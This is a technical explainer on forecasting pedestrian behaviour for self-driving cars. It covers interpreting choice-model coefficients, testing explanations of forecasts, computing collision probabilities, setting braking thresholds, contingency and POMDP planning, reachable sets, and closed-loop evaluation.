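The case for meaningful parameters is strongest for discrete choice models. In the earlier example, someone already walking across the road has utilities of 0 for slowing down, 1 for keeping pace and −0.5 for speeding up. Suppose that the frontal collision risk r, as defined in the nine-move study, adds 3r to the utility of slowing down, where 3 is the coefficient. For a car straight ahead and two seconds from collision, r is 1/3, so slowing down gains 1 in utility and, as before, its probability rises from 0.23 to 0.45.

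Because the coefficient on r is 3, raising r from 0 to 1/3 multiplies the odds of slowing down rather than keeping pace by exp(3 × 1/3), or about 2.72, whatever the other utilities are.

The marginal effect is the rate at which a probability changes as a variable increases. If the variable x affects only the utility of move i, with coefficient β, the marginal effect is

∂P(i)/∂x = β × P(i) × (1 − P(i)).

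Here the slope of the probability with respect to r is 3 × 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.74, so an increase of 0.01 in r raises the probability of slowing down by about 0.74 percentage points.

The elasticity is the percentage change in the probability when the variable rises by 1%:

E(i) = (∂P(i)/∂x) × x/P(i) = β × x × (1 − P(i)).

This gives 3 × 1/3 × 0.55 = 0.55. If the collision is 0.03 s closer, r rises by 1% and the probability of slowing down rises from 45.0% to 45.2%.

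The marginal effect and the elasticity both depend on the situation, which makes them easy to misread. At r = 0, for example, the marginal effect is 0.53 and the elasticity is zero. In their February study with two moves, Al-Haideri and Farooq found that the marginal effect of the remaining distance peaked at around 15 to 20 m, and suggested that pedestrians might change strategy partway across. But in a plain logit, the marginal effect always peaks where the probability passes 50%, so a peak alone is weak evidence of a change in behaviour. Remaining distance also had the largest elasticities of the eight variables despite having the smallest coefficient, 0.099, probably because the elasticity multiplies the coefficient by the variable, and distances in metres are large numbers.

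*Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) adds that such quantities describe relationships in the observed data, not the effect of deliberately changing a variable. A planner deliberately changes a variable when it brakes. If cars in the recordings came close mainly to people who were already hurrying, the coefficient would reflect that hurrying as well as any effect of the car.

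### Does a car ahead make people speed up or slow down?

The two 2026 studies by Al-Haideri and Farooq can be compared to check whether such parameters mean what they appear to mean, because both use nuScenes, ResLogit and the same formula for frontal risk. The odds in the table are calculated from the coefficients alone, without the residual layers, on the assumption that the risk entered the models in its natural units.

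| | Two moves (February) | Nine moves (March) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,875 from nuScenes | 1,830 from nuScenes, 863 from Argoverse 2 |
| Coefficient on frontal risk | 1.900, favouring speeding up | 0.036, favouring slowing down |
| Standard error | 0.013 | 0.328 |
| Car straight ahead, two seconds from collision | Odds of speeding up × 1.88 | Odds of slowing down × 1.01 |

The March coefficient has a p-value of 0.91, meaning that if frontal risk had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up 91% of the time. The 95% interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.68, so the effect could be positive or negative. Only the two destination weights are clearly different from zero, at −3.18 for distance (p = 0.0001) and −1.28 for direction (p = 0.001), and both apply to variables that a car on the road wouldn't have.

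Al-Haideri and Farooq nevertheless interpret the sign from March, suggesting that people slow down because a car closing in from the front seems more threatening. In February they had tentatively suggested that people hurry to get out of the car's way. Both explanations are plausible, so plausibility alone is weak evidence for either.

### What could have reversed the sign

The studies define the moves differently. In the February study, anyone who kept at least 99% of their speed counted as speeding up, so the coefficient of 1.900 may partly reflect people who keep walking at the same pace in front of a car. In the March study, keeping pace was a separate choice, and frontal risk could affect only the utilities of the three slowing moves, so that model has no coefficient for speeding up in response to a car ahead.

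The models also differ in their other variables. The February model includes the frontal risk three seconds earlier, with a coefficient of −2.436. If the risk has stayed the same for three seconds, the coefficients for current and earlier risk add up to −0.54, which favours slowing down. If the car has approached steadily and is now two seconds from collision, the risk has doubled from 1/6 to 1/3, and the net effect on utility is +0.23, which favours speeding up. The March model leaves out the earlier risk, so it applies the same coefficient in both situations.

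The February model also includes looming, the rate at which the car appears to grow in the pedestrian's view. For a car straight ahead, this rate relative to the car's apparent size is roughly 1 divided by the time to collision, so looming and frontal risk rise together. The coefficient on frontal risk describes what happens when risk rises but looming stays the same, which a pedestrian facing an oncoming car would hardly ever experience. Al-Haideri and Farooq also tried the distance to the car and dropped it, partly because its sign was counter-intuitive. Dropping variables for that reason makes the signs of the remaining coefficients weaker evidence.

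Argoverse 2 supplied 32% of the March steps, and the people in that dataset may have behaved differently. Separate estimates for each dataset would show whether they did.

The standard errors may explain why the February result looked so certain. For March, the researchers used a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of related steps, such as all those of one pedestrian, and refits the model. This avoids treating fourteen steps by one person as fourteen independent observations. The February study doesn't state its method, and its errors look too small. In a plain logit with two options and n steps, the standard error of a coefficient is at least

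2/(√n × typical size of the variable).

With 1,312 training steps and a risk that never exceeds 1, this is at least 0.055. An error of 0.013 would require about 23,000 steps. Residual layers could change this limit, but all eight published errors lie between 0.012 and 0.014 even though the variables have very different scales. The published errors may instead measure how much the coefficients varied over the study's 1,000 repeated training runs. That variation shows whether training is stable, but not whether data from different pedestrians would produce the same coefficients.

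A wider margin of error for March doesn't alone remove the conflict, because the February effect would correspond to about −1.9 on slowing down, nearly six of March's standard errors from the March estimate. To find the cause, a researcher would have to change one thing at a time, starting by fitting both sets of moves to the same nuScenes steps with the same variables.

### Why synthetic pedestrians can't confirm the model

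Al-Haideri and Farooq also refitted the nine-move model to the synthetic steps mentioned earlier, which the fitted model had generated. The new estimate for frontal risk was 0.039, close to the original 0.036, but its p-value fell from 0.91 to 0.002.

The fall in the p-value is not new evidence about pedestrians. Suppose the fitted 0.036 is wrong and a car ahead makes people speed up. The synthetic pedestrians would still behave according to 0.036, because the model generated their choices, and refitting would recover roughly that number. Any wrong model would pass the same test if the fitting procedure worked. The researcher can also make the p-value as small as desired by generating more synthetic data. The two p-values aren't comparable either, because the researcher switched to a bootstrap that treats every synthetic step as independent.

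The researchers call the exercise a check of internal consistency, but they also say the matching signs support a consistent behavioural interpretation. That doesn't follow, because evidence for such an interpretation would have to come from pedestrians whose data weren't used in the fitting.

### How the residual layers can override the readable part

Even a precisely estimated coefficient might not describe what ResLogit does, because the residual layers alter the utilities before the model computes probabilities. We can see this by adding one residual layer to the example with three moves, where the only nonzero weight is a 2 from slowing down to itself. With no frontal risk, the layer subtracts ln 2 from all three utilities, so the probability of slowing down is still 23%. At r = 1/3, the readable utility of slowing down rises from 0 to 1, but the layer now subtracts ln(1 + exp(2)), or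 2.13, from it. The corrected utility falls from −0.69 to −1.13, and the probability of slowing down drops to 16%, although a reader would expect 45% from the coefficient of +3.

When Wong and Farooq modelled Montreal trips, the coefficient for trip distance by car changed sign, from 0.354 in the plain logit to −0.113 in the 16-layer ResLogit. Its elasticity changed from 0.178 to −0.103. The ResLogit predicted trips better, but that doesn't establish which sign correctly describes travellers. Wong and Farooq also caution that they can't guarantee the precision of standard errors in heavily regularised models.

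Statisticians call this a problem of identification. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (2023) defines the readable part of a mixed model as identified if no truly different readable part gives the same loss. *deepregression* (2021) uses the example of an outcome equal to 2x plus noise, with x going into both a linear term and a neural network. The predictions are the same whether the linear term has a slope of 2 and the network contributes nothing, or the linear term has a slope of 5 and the network contributes −3x. A step called orthogonalization removes from the network's output whatever the linear term could express, so the software can recover the slope of 2.

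ResLogit has no such step, and its residual layers work directly on the readable utilities. Wong and Farooq argue that its shortcut connections let the model keep learning the coefficients even if the layers aren't identified. That helps training, but it doesn't guarantee that only one set of coefficients fits the data.

Elasticities are safer if the developer computes them from the final probabilities, which include the effect of the residual layers. They then show how the whole model responds to a small change in an input, even when that input's coefficient has the opposite sign. A developer can also switch off the residual layers and count how often the most probable move changes.

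The Social Anchors model adds a network's scores to those from its readable rules, so the developer can compare their sizes for each forecast. Kothari and colleagues show one scene in which the rule about following people ahead outweighs the network's scores, and the model predicts slowing down. In a similar scene, the rule's score is weaker and the network's scores lead the model to predict a constant speed. The readable rules can't explain that second forecast, but the comparison shows that they didn't determine it. The researchers illustrate their explanations with selected scenes and don't measure how often the network's scores determine the forecast.

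### Goals, templates and attention in coordinate models

Engineers can also explain forecasts from coordinate models. *TSCA-Net* (Rahman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores every point on a map as a possible destination, samples 20 goals and generates one path for each. At every step, the network that predicts the pedestrian's movement receives the remaining displacement to the goal. The goal is therefore part of the computation rather than a description added afterwards, and an engineer can move it to see how the path changes.

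The goal map does not explain why the model scored one pavement higher than the other. The network also scores each point separately between 0 and 1, and the scores need not add up to 1, so a value of 0.3 on the far pavement does not mean a 30% chance that the pedestrian will go there.

*Recall to Predict* (2026) retrieves 32 motion templates from a stored bank and refines them into forecasts. An engineer can check whether the model retrieved any template for stepping out, which helps to locate a failure. Its developers argue that showing the templates eliminates the "black box", but the retrieval and refinement are both learned, and a list of templates doesn't explain either.

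Attention maps are a more common kind of explanation. They show the weights that determine how much a network draws on each neighbour's features. *VISTA* (2025) describes a scene in which one pedestrian's weights gradually shift toward the only person on a plausible collision course, and calls this a clear rationale for the prediction. In an example from *TPK* (Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025), another forecasting model gives almost no weight to the road user directly ahead and a lot to one far behind.

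Baden and colleagues steer the weights with a rule that favours neighbours who are close or approaching quickly. They report that the weights tended to depart further from the rule when predictions were wrong, so a large departure could serve as a warning. But training a network to produce weights that follow a sensible rule makes the explanation plausible without showing that it is faithful. The rule also applies only to the encoder's last stage. Earlier layers can already have mixed information about a distant car into other road users' features, so a weight near zero doesn't prove that the car had no influence.

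*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which attention weights often did not match other measures of importance. It also cites tests in which some saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that most affect an output, looked much the same whatever the network had learned.

### Removing a road user and running the model again

A more direct method is to remove something from the input and see whether the forecast changes. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people label the road users who influenced a human driver in Waymo's public dataset, then deleted others who had no influence. The forecasting error changed by 25–38%, though with a sound model it should hardly have changed.

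*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) criticizes the test for removing road users in groups when people had labelled them one at a time. If two parked vans both block a pedestrian's way, removing only one changes nothing, but removing both opens a path. Some of the changes in forecasts that counted against the models may therefore have been reasonable.

Shapley values handle such overlaps by adding the road users in many different orders and averaging how much each one changes the result. Ten neighbours have 1,024 possible subsets, so researchers usually use only a sample of the orders. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) used this method and found that forecasts on common datasets depended mostly on the person's own past path. On data with more interaction, the models learned to use information about neighbours.

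Jost and colleagues applied Shapley values to vehicle forecasts. One model had a best-of-ten ADE of 1.12 m without any neighbours, 1.05 m with all of them, and 0.96 m with only those that had improved the forecast. The last figure overstates the benefit of filtering, because the researchers used the true outcome to pick the helpful neighbours. Picking them this way would lower the error even if each neighbour's effect were random.

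More troublingly, they found that five copies of the same design, trained on the same data, agreed on which neighbours were helpful only about as often as chance would predict, even though a single trained model gave consistent results over repeated runs. An explanation can therefore be faithful to one copy and wrong for the next, so a developer has to repeat the analysis after every retraining. Such an explanation also can't reliably show how people influence one another.

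However, the forecasts did depend more on relevant road users than on others. Removing those that people had labelled as influential changed the error of two models by 62% and 73%, while removing the rest changed it by 13% and 17%. These results are for vehicles, so a developer would need to repeat the test on pedestrians before relying on it.

### Testing reasons given in words

Some recent driving models output a reason in words, then the car's own path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found that the most accurate path predictors were among the most likely to give reasons that didn't match the path. Pinocchio, a model designed to reduce such mismatches, had the most consistent reasons overall, but its average displacement error (ADE) was about 5% higher.

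*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers erase the object named in the model's stated reason from the camera images, keep the car's motion history, and let the model produce a new reason and a new path. If the reason changes and the path doesn't, the object probably had little influence on the path. The researchers compare any change with the effect of blanking the cameras, since some models hardly react to images. In *What Do They See?* (2026), the researchers erase objects one by one and rank them by how far the average path shifts. An engineer could test a pedestrian forecast the same way, by erasing the approaching car and checking whether the 30% chance of stepping out changes.

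Erasing an object can show that it matters, but not how the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) examines a driving planner with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent the planner's internal activity using only a few active features at a time. Researchers can then change a feature and observe the effect on the plan. If a feature appears to represent a pedestrian at the kerb, changing it should alter the plan in a way consistent with that interpretation.

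A crash investigator with the original software and sensor data can test how one input affected the forecast by changing only that input and rerunning the model. It is harder to determine what the pedestrian would have done if the car had braked earlier. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) notes that such questions come up in incident analysis and liability assessment. Its method keeps other road users' recorded movements, which is reasonable for about a second after the car's action changes, because people need roughly that long to react. After that, the pedestrian might have responded to the braking, and the recording can't show how.

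## Using the forecast to yield, brake and plan

A planner uses the forecast to choose a speed and a path for the car, and repeats the calculation several times a second. It can use a forecast of positions to compute the probability of a collision on each path the car could take, or a forecast of actions to prepare a response to each action. In both cases it needs a rule for how much risk justifies braking.

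### From positions to a collision probability

Let A_t be the area the car would cover at a future time t, widened by about half the width of a person. With a grid forecast, such as that of Jain and colleagues, the probability that the pedestrian is in that area at that time is

c_t = Σ p_t(g), over all cells g in A_t.

With a continuous forecast, an integral replaces the sum.

The planner then needs P, the probability of a collision at any time along the path. Simply adding the moments gives an upper limit,

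P ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T,

which is never too low but can be far too high. Many planners instead treat the moments as independent, which gives

P = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) … (1 − c_T).

In the kerb example, a 4.5 m long car that drives on is passing the pedestrian from 2.88 s to 3.20 s. Someone who stepped out at the start is in the car's strip for all of that time. If the forecast has a step every 0.1 s, four steps fall in this interval, each with a collision probability of 0.3. Their sum is 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, and the independence formula gives 76%. With a step every 0.05 s, there are seven steps and the formula gives 92%. The true risk is 30% in both cases, because the same 30% of futures cause the collision at every step.

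Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, point out that the independence formula approaches 1 as the time steps get finer, so almost every path seems certain to end in a collision. They consider independence reasonable for something that changes much faster than the robot moves, such as falling debris or a stream of people. For a pillar whose position is fixed but uncertain, they compute the probability once, over the whole area the robot sweeps. A pedestrian who has already decided whether to cross is more like the pillar, because that one unknown decision determines the outcome at every moment.

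Forecasts that attach probabilities to whole paths avoid the problem:

P = Σ_k π_k × P(collision | path k).

For the kerb, P is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 30%, whatever the time step. Separate forecasts for each moment only narrow P to between 30% and 100%.

Another remedy is to count only the probability that newly enters the car's area during each interval, as *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling [with Appendices]* (2020) does for robots and *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications* (2017) does for cars. At the kerb, a probability of 0.3 enters once and none enters later. But the car version needs the other road user's position and speed at the boundary, and a plain grid doesn't include speeds. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) notes that some approximations make every plan look too risky, while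 others underestimate the probability and let unsafe plans through.

### How much risk justifies braking

Let C be the cost of a collision and B the cost of braking, in the same units. The probability of a collision is p_go if the car drives on and p_brake if it brakes. Driving on has an expected cost of p_go × C, and braking has an expected cost of B + p_brake × C. Braking is therefore cheaper when

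(p_go − p_brake) × C > B.

If the car can brake in time to rule out a collision, p_brake is zero and the car should brake when p_go > B/C. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as braking, this threshold is 0.1%.

Suppose the true risk is 2%, but the model outputs 0.05%. The planner computes an expected cost of 0.5B for driving on, which is less than the cost B of braking, so the car drives on. The true expected cost of driving on is 20B, which is 19B more than braking. If the model instead outputs 2% when the true risk is 0.05%, the car brakes at a cost of B when driving on would have had an expected cost of 0.5B, a loss of 0.5B per encounter. The loss from underestimating the risk is therefore 38 times as large here as the loss from overestimating it, though both errors are just under two percentage points and would look equally minor in an expected calibration error.

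The ratio of 1,000 is a judgment by a company or its regulator about how to weigh an injury against delay and discomfort, so no experiment can supply it. It also changes from one encounter to the next, because a collision at 10 km/h does less harm than one at 50 km/h, and hard braking is worse than gentle braking. If hard braking is 20 times as bad as gentle braking, its threshold is 2%. A 1% risk then justifies gentle braking now but not hard braking a second later, so the risk in a forecast that arrives late may be too low to justify the harder braking needed by then.

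### The kerb example with four kinds of forecast

The pedestrian at the kerb has a 30% chance of being in the car's strip, far above either threshold. To stop with gentle braking, the car must decide within about 0.3 s. The table shows what a planner would do with each forecast at a threshold of 0.1%.

| Forecast | Risk the planner computes | Does it brake while gentle braking is still enough? |
|---|---|---|
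| Single point, 1.2 m from the kerb | None, since the point is outside the strip | No |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 29% | Yes |
| Cross-or-wait label, 0.3 for crossing | 30% if "cross" means stepping out at once, about 3% if it means between one and two seconds from now | Yes, if the planner receives the probability |
| Nine moves relative to current speed | None, since every move from a standstill stays at a standstill | No |

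The label is good enough here because even its lower reading is 30 times the threshold. But many classifiers report "crossing" only when the probability reaches 50%, and a planner given only that yes-or-no answer would drive on.

With either the single-point forecast or the nine-move model, the planner has to wait until the pedestrian moves. After two new frames, 0.4 s from now, the pedestrian is 0.56 m into the road and the tracker can estimate a speed. If the pedestrian slows down, keeps pace or speeds up and then holds the new speed until the front of the car arrives, they will be 2.3 m, 4.0 m or 5.8 m out, respectively. Only the 4.0 m position is inside the strip. With the earlier probabilities of 0.23, 0.63 and 0.14 for these three actions, the nine-move model now gives a risk of about 63%. The car can stop by braking at 3.2 m/s², slightly above the gentle 3 m/s². If the model needed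 a full second of walking first, the car would have to brake at 4.4 m/s².

At 40 m, then, a poor forecast makes the ride somewhat less comfortable, but at 25 m it could lead to a collision. The pedestrian would be just inside the strip after 1.8 s, and the car would have to start braking hard within 0.34 s to stop in time. If the planner waited 0.4 s for two frames, the car would reach the pedestrian at about 11 km/h.

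### What needless braking costs

A car with a threshold of 0.1% brakes mostly for people who would have stayed where they were. If one in 500 people standing at a kerb steps out, each poses a 0.2% risk, so the car brakes for all 500. This is the right policy if hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, but passengers and the people driving behind have to put up with the frequent braking.

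Sudden braking and swerving during robotaxi testing caused at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, according to US workplace-safety records obtained by TechCrunch and cited in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026). One Waymo car braked so hard after detecting children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. Zoox test drivers said their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, including for things the system had wrongly detected.

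We can't tell from these records how often a forecast was at fault, because some of the braking came from false detections and braking for the children may well have been correct. Estrada (2026) adds in *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* that injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles, so the higher count doesn't mean the cars brake more harshly than before.

Sudden braking can also hurt people outside the car. According to a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), US regulators opened an inquiry in May 2024 after two Zoox test cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct the braking, and the regulators later closed the inquiry after concluding that a software update had solved the problem.

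The decision to brake should therefore account for the risk to whoever is following. Suppose a hard stop has a one in 100 chance of injuring a motorcyclist close behind as badly as a collision would injure the pedestrian. That adds one percentage point to the threshold for hard braking, raising it from 2% to 3% in the example above. But it would be a mistake to reduce this risk by suppressing the brakes until the forecast is certain. The test car in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, described in the next section, had a built-in delay to avoid false alarms.

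### Planning for several actions at once

The threshold rule treats braking as a single decision, but a car can often put off part of it. In contingency planning, the planner prepares a separate plan for each thing the pedestrian might do and requires all the plans to start with the same moves. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, describe a version that chooses the plans together so as to minimise

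Σ_s π_s × (cost of plan s),

where s runs over the branches, one for each possibility or group of similar possibilities, and π_s is usually the branch's probability. The planner must also meet two conditions:

- plan s avoids a collision if possibility s happens;
- all plans use the same steering and acceleration until a branching time t_b.

By the branching time, the car should have observed enough to choose which plan to follow. The car has to commit while still uncertain if this time comes too early, and may miss a manoeuvre that was open to it if it comes too late. Bouzidi and colleagues compute the latest time at which the car can still carry out every plan.

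For the pedestrian at the kerb, the planner uses the forecast's two actions, "wait" and "step out", as its branches, and adds a walking speed and a starting time. If the car holds its speed for one second, it receives five new frames and can then stop for someone who has stepped out by braking at 4.4 m/s². If both branches instead begin with light braking at 1 m/s² for that second, the car then needs to brake at only 3.7 m/s² to stop. If the pedestrian waits, the car has lost 3.6 km/h and can speed up again.

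In contingency planning, the probabilities affect only how much comfort and progress count in each branch. The car must avoid a collision on every branch, however unlikely. A pedestrian who might step out therefore gets much the same protection whether the forecast probability of stepping out is 0.05% or 2%, so contingency planning is less sensitive to badly calibrated probabilities than the threshold rule. The pedestrian loses this protection if the forecast contains no path for stepping out, or if the planner discards that path to save computing time.

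The main difficulty is the number of branches. Three one-second steps of the nine-move model give 729 sequences for one pedestrian, and keeping only the most probable could discard dangerous ones. Bouzidi and colleagues instead work out which stretch of road is safe for the car under each prediction, then merge predictions whose safe stretches largely overlap. More merging reduces computation but makes the car drive more cautiously, because a merged branch allows only what is safe under all of its predictions.

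A second chance to brake also changes the threshold. Let H be the cost of a hard stop and ε the chance that a late stop fails, for example because another car hides the pedestrian's first step. Waiting has an expected cost of about p × (H + εC), so gentle braking now is worthwhile when

p × (H + εC) > B.

With H = 20B and C = 1,000B, the threshold for braking now is 5% if a late stop always works and 3.3% if it fails one time in 100. It returns to about 0.1% if the car has no chance to stop later. At the kerb, a 30% risk justifies braking now in all three cases. At a 2% risk, the car can wait only if late stops work at least 97% of the time.

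### Updating a belief about intentions

A more general method is to treat the encounter as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which some facts stay hidden. As the survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes, planners for driving among pedestrians often treat people's positions and speeds as known and their intentions as hidden. The planner keeps a belief, meaning a probability b(i) for each intention i, and updates it after every observation:

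new b(i) is proportional to b(i) × P(observation | i, the car's last action).

Suppose the belief that the pedestrian at the kerb is stepping out starts at 0.3. After 0.2 s, the tracker detects movement toward the road in 80% of the cases where someone has stepped out, and in 5% of the cases where someone is only shifting their weight. If it detects movement, the belief rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.035), or 87%. If it doesn't, the belief falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.665), or 8%. The second frame would be much more informative, since someone who has stepped out has moved 0.56 m by then, but it arrives after the last moment for gentle braking, and a first frame without detected movement isn't enough to let this car drive on.

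The planner then looks for the action with the best expected outcome over the whole encounter, taking into account what it will learn along the way. This lets it choose an action partly to get information. According to the survey, a planner that adopts the most likely intention can't plan to find out more and does badly when it needs to. In *PORCA* (2018), the simulated car creeps forward through a crowd to make its intention clear, and the pedestrians give way.

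Planning further ahead can improve both safety and speed. In simulated heavy traffic, *Simulating Autonomous Driving in Massive Mixed Urban Traffic* (2020) compared a POMDP planner with one that tried several immediate actions, each followed by a fixed routine. The POMDP planner had 0.00069 collisions per step, compared with 0.00095 for the other planner, and an average speed of 4.5 m/s, compared with 2.1 m/s. To save computation, some systems choose the path first and use the POMDP only to control speed. *Intention-Aware Navigation in Crowds with Extended-Space POMDP Planning* (2022) reports that this led to collisions with pedestrians because the path planner did not account for uncertain intentions.

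### Bounding every position a pedestrian could reach

Set-based prediction computes the reachable set, which contains every position the pedestrian could occupy at a given time, without using probabilities. The planner then keeps the car out of that set. Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, define the set as all positions reachable from any starting point consistent with the sensors, at any permitted velocity, with an allowance for noise. In the simplest case, it is a disc whose radius is the pedestrian's top speed multiplied by the time.

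Such a set can stop a car completely. Suppose the car must never hit the pedestrian at the kerb, even if they run straight into the road at 3 m/s. At every moment the car must either be able to stop before reaching them or have time to get its full length past. The hardest moment comes when it passes the last point at which hard braking would still stop it. From there, at a constant speed v in metres per second, it needs

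0.3 + v/12 + 4.5/v seconds

to get clear. The first two terms come from the stopping distance, and the third is the time the car takes to cover its own length. The total is smallest at about 7.3 m/s (26 km/h), where it is 1.5 s. A runner covers the 2.5 m to the strip in 0.83 s. No constant speed satisfies the rule, so the car has to stop and wait for the person to leave.

If the planner assumes that people never exceed 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian needs 1.79 s to reach the strip. The car may then pass at any speed from 3.9 to 14.0 m/s, which just includes its current speed of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The guarantee would not cover a running child. The assumed top speed therefore determines whether the car can drive down an ordinary street and which pedestrians the guarantee covers.

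Söderlund and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a zebra crossing where one pedestrian's set blocks two approaching cars. To shrink the set, they use only recorded movements by people with the same type of behaviour, a similar heading and a compatible starting position. The guarantee then holds only if the software classifies the behaviour correctly and the recordings contain the most extreme movements possible. They leave open how a planner should allow for an uncertain classification. This is a serious gap, because the best crossing classifiers described earlier miss 12% of crossings on PIE.

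Other researchers shrink the sets by assuming that people obey traffic rules, or by learning the sets from data. *Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses learned sets and evaluates them by how often they contain the true future motion and how much area they cover. Learned sets are much like the calibrated regions described earlier, except that their coverage is measured rather than guaranteed. Full reachable sets are still useful as a backstop over short horizons, because even a runner covers only 1.5 m in half a second.

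### When the pedestrian reacts to the car

Pedestrians react to what the car does, but the calculations so far have used the same forecast for every plan the car might choose. Suppose that 80% of people at a kerb like this one step out if an approaching car slows down, and 5% if it keeps its speed. Suppose also that a third of the drivers in the training recordings slowed down. A model that doesn't take the car's plan as an input learns the average, 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3, or 30%.

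This forecast is six times too high if the car keeps its speed, which may cause needless braking, and far too low if the car slows down. The low forecast is harmless if the car goes on to stop, but dangerous if the car slows for some other reason, such as a bend, and then speeds up again as the pedestrian starts to cross, thinking it was yielding.

The obvious remedy is to compute a separate forecast for each plan. *Efficient Behavior-aware Control of Automated Vehicles at Crosswalks* (Jayaraman, Robert and colleagues, 2020) does this with a gap-acceptance model, which assumes that people cross if they judge the gap before the next car to be long enough. Since the gap depends on the car's speed and distance, the crossing forecast changes with the plan. In simulation, the controller planned further ahead and handled a wider range of encounters than one that followed fixed rules.

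A forecast for each plan can also be dangerous, because the 5% might not apply when a car keeps its speed regardless of what the pedestrian is doing. Human drivers may have kept their speed mainly when they could see that the pedestrian was looking at a phone or talking to a friend, and so was less likely to cross. A planner that uses the 5% as if driving on made people wait could drive on in front of someone who is about to cross. To rule this out, a developer needs data in which the car's behaviour didn't depend on such cues, for example from a simulator with human participants.

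Caution on both sides causes a different problem. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, describe deadlocks in which car and pedestrian each wait for the other. To detect who is likely to go first, they compute the acceleration that one party would need in order to reach the meeting point at the same moment as the other:

a = 2(d − vT)/T²,

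where d and v are that party's distance and speed, and T is the time the other party needs to get there. For someone who has just set off from the kerb, with the meeting point in the middle of the strip, this is 2(3.5 − 1.4 × 2.88)/2.88², or −0.13 m/s². The negative sign means that the pedestrian would have to slow down to meet the car, and so tends to go first. But the value is close to zero, so the order could easily change.

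Sun and colleagues fitted a boundary on T² and 2(d − vT) to 275 encounters from the inD drone recordings, once from each party's point of view. The boundary predicted who went first with 95–96% accuracy. Each encounter supplied many data points, and those just before the crossing are easy to predict, so accuracy is probably lower early in an encounter.

People also adapt over weeks and months. Sun and colleagues warn that pedestrians may bully cars that always give way. Carscoops' *PSA* describes a clip from September 2026 in which a man hides behind a pole and repeatedly jumps out in front of a Tesla Cybercab. The car stops every time, and another car gets stuck behind it. A model trained before people learned that these cars stop would underestimate how often pedestrians step out.

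### Changing the predictor and keeping the planner

Avineri and colleagues caution that their models' lower forecasting errors aren't evidence of fewer crashes, because they didn't test braking or steering. A closed-loop test includes both, since a planner uses the forecasts to drive a simulated car. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) ran eight predictors with each of two planners in 50 difficult scenes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. One planner used only the most likely path of each road user, and the other was a contingency planner. The forecasting error in the table is the average displacement error of the closest of six predicted paths during the simulation.

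| Predictor | Forecasting error | Collisions, most likely path only | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast (replayed recording) | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer, 74% smaller | 0.88 m | 10% | 4% |
| Motion Transformer | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% |
| Motion Transformer, 86% smaller | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% |
| AutoBot | 1.07 m | 14% | 8% |
| AutoBot, 50% smaller | 1.18 m | 14% | 4% |
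| Simple motion rules, no map or neighbours | 1.52 m | 18% | 4% |

Whichever predictor was used, the contingency planner collided less often than the simpler planner, with an average collision rate of 5% compared with 14%. Even with a perfect forecast, the simpler planner collided in six of 50 scenes. Part of the improvement comes from slower driving, since the contingency planner's average speeds were 6–16% lower.

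The differences between predictors are much less certain. Each scene counts for two percentage points, so collision rates of 2% and 8% represent one collision and four. The researchers' overall driving score, which also counts progress and comfort, separates the predictors somewhat better. With the contingency planner, the score was 0.75 for the simple motion rules and 0.79 to 0.85 for the neural networks, but among the networks a lower forecasting error didn't reliably lead to a higher score. The simpler planner did worst with the two AutoBot models, whose most likely predicted path changed most from one moment to the next.

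The other road users in this experiment replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the car. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, used a simulator in which pedestrians, cyclists and cars do react. They tested eight predictors with two planners, running each predictor in 50 scenarios per experiment. How well the car drove was significantly related to the predictors' errors measured during the drives, but not to their average errors on a fixed dataset. Tran and colleagues estimate that road users' reactions to the car explain 70–77% of the mismatch between dataset error and driving quality.

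Computing time also mattered, because the more advanced of the two planners ran the predictor repeatedly while searching for a plan. In real time, this planner had a driving score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 with constant velocity, which takes 1 ms, and 0.62 with HiVT, a neural network that takes 24 ms. When the researchers slowed the simulation to give the planner 30 times as long, the scores were 0.76 and 0.75. They left out HOME, the only grid forecaster on their list, because it ran too slowly to test in this way. The advanced planner rarely collided with others, so safety in these scores means keeping at least 1 m from them.

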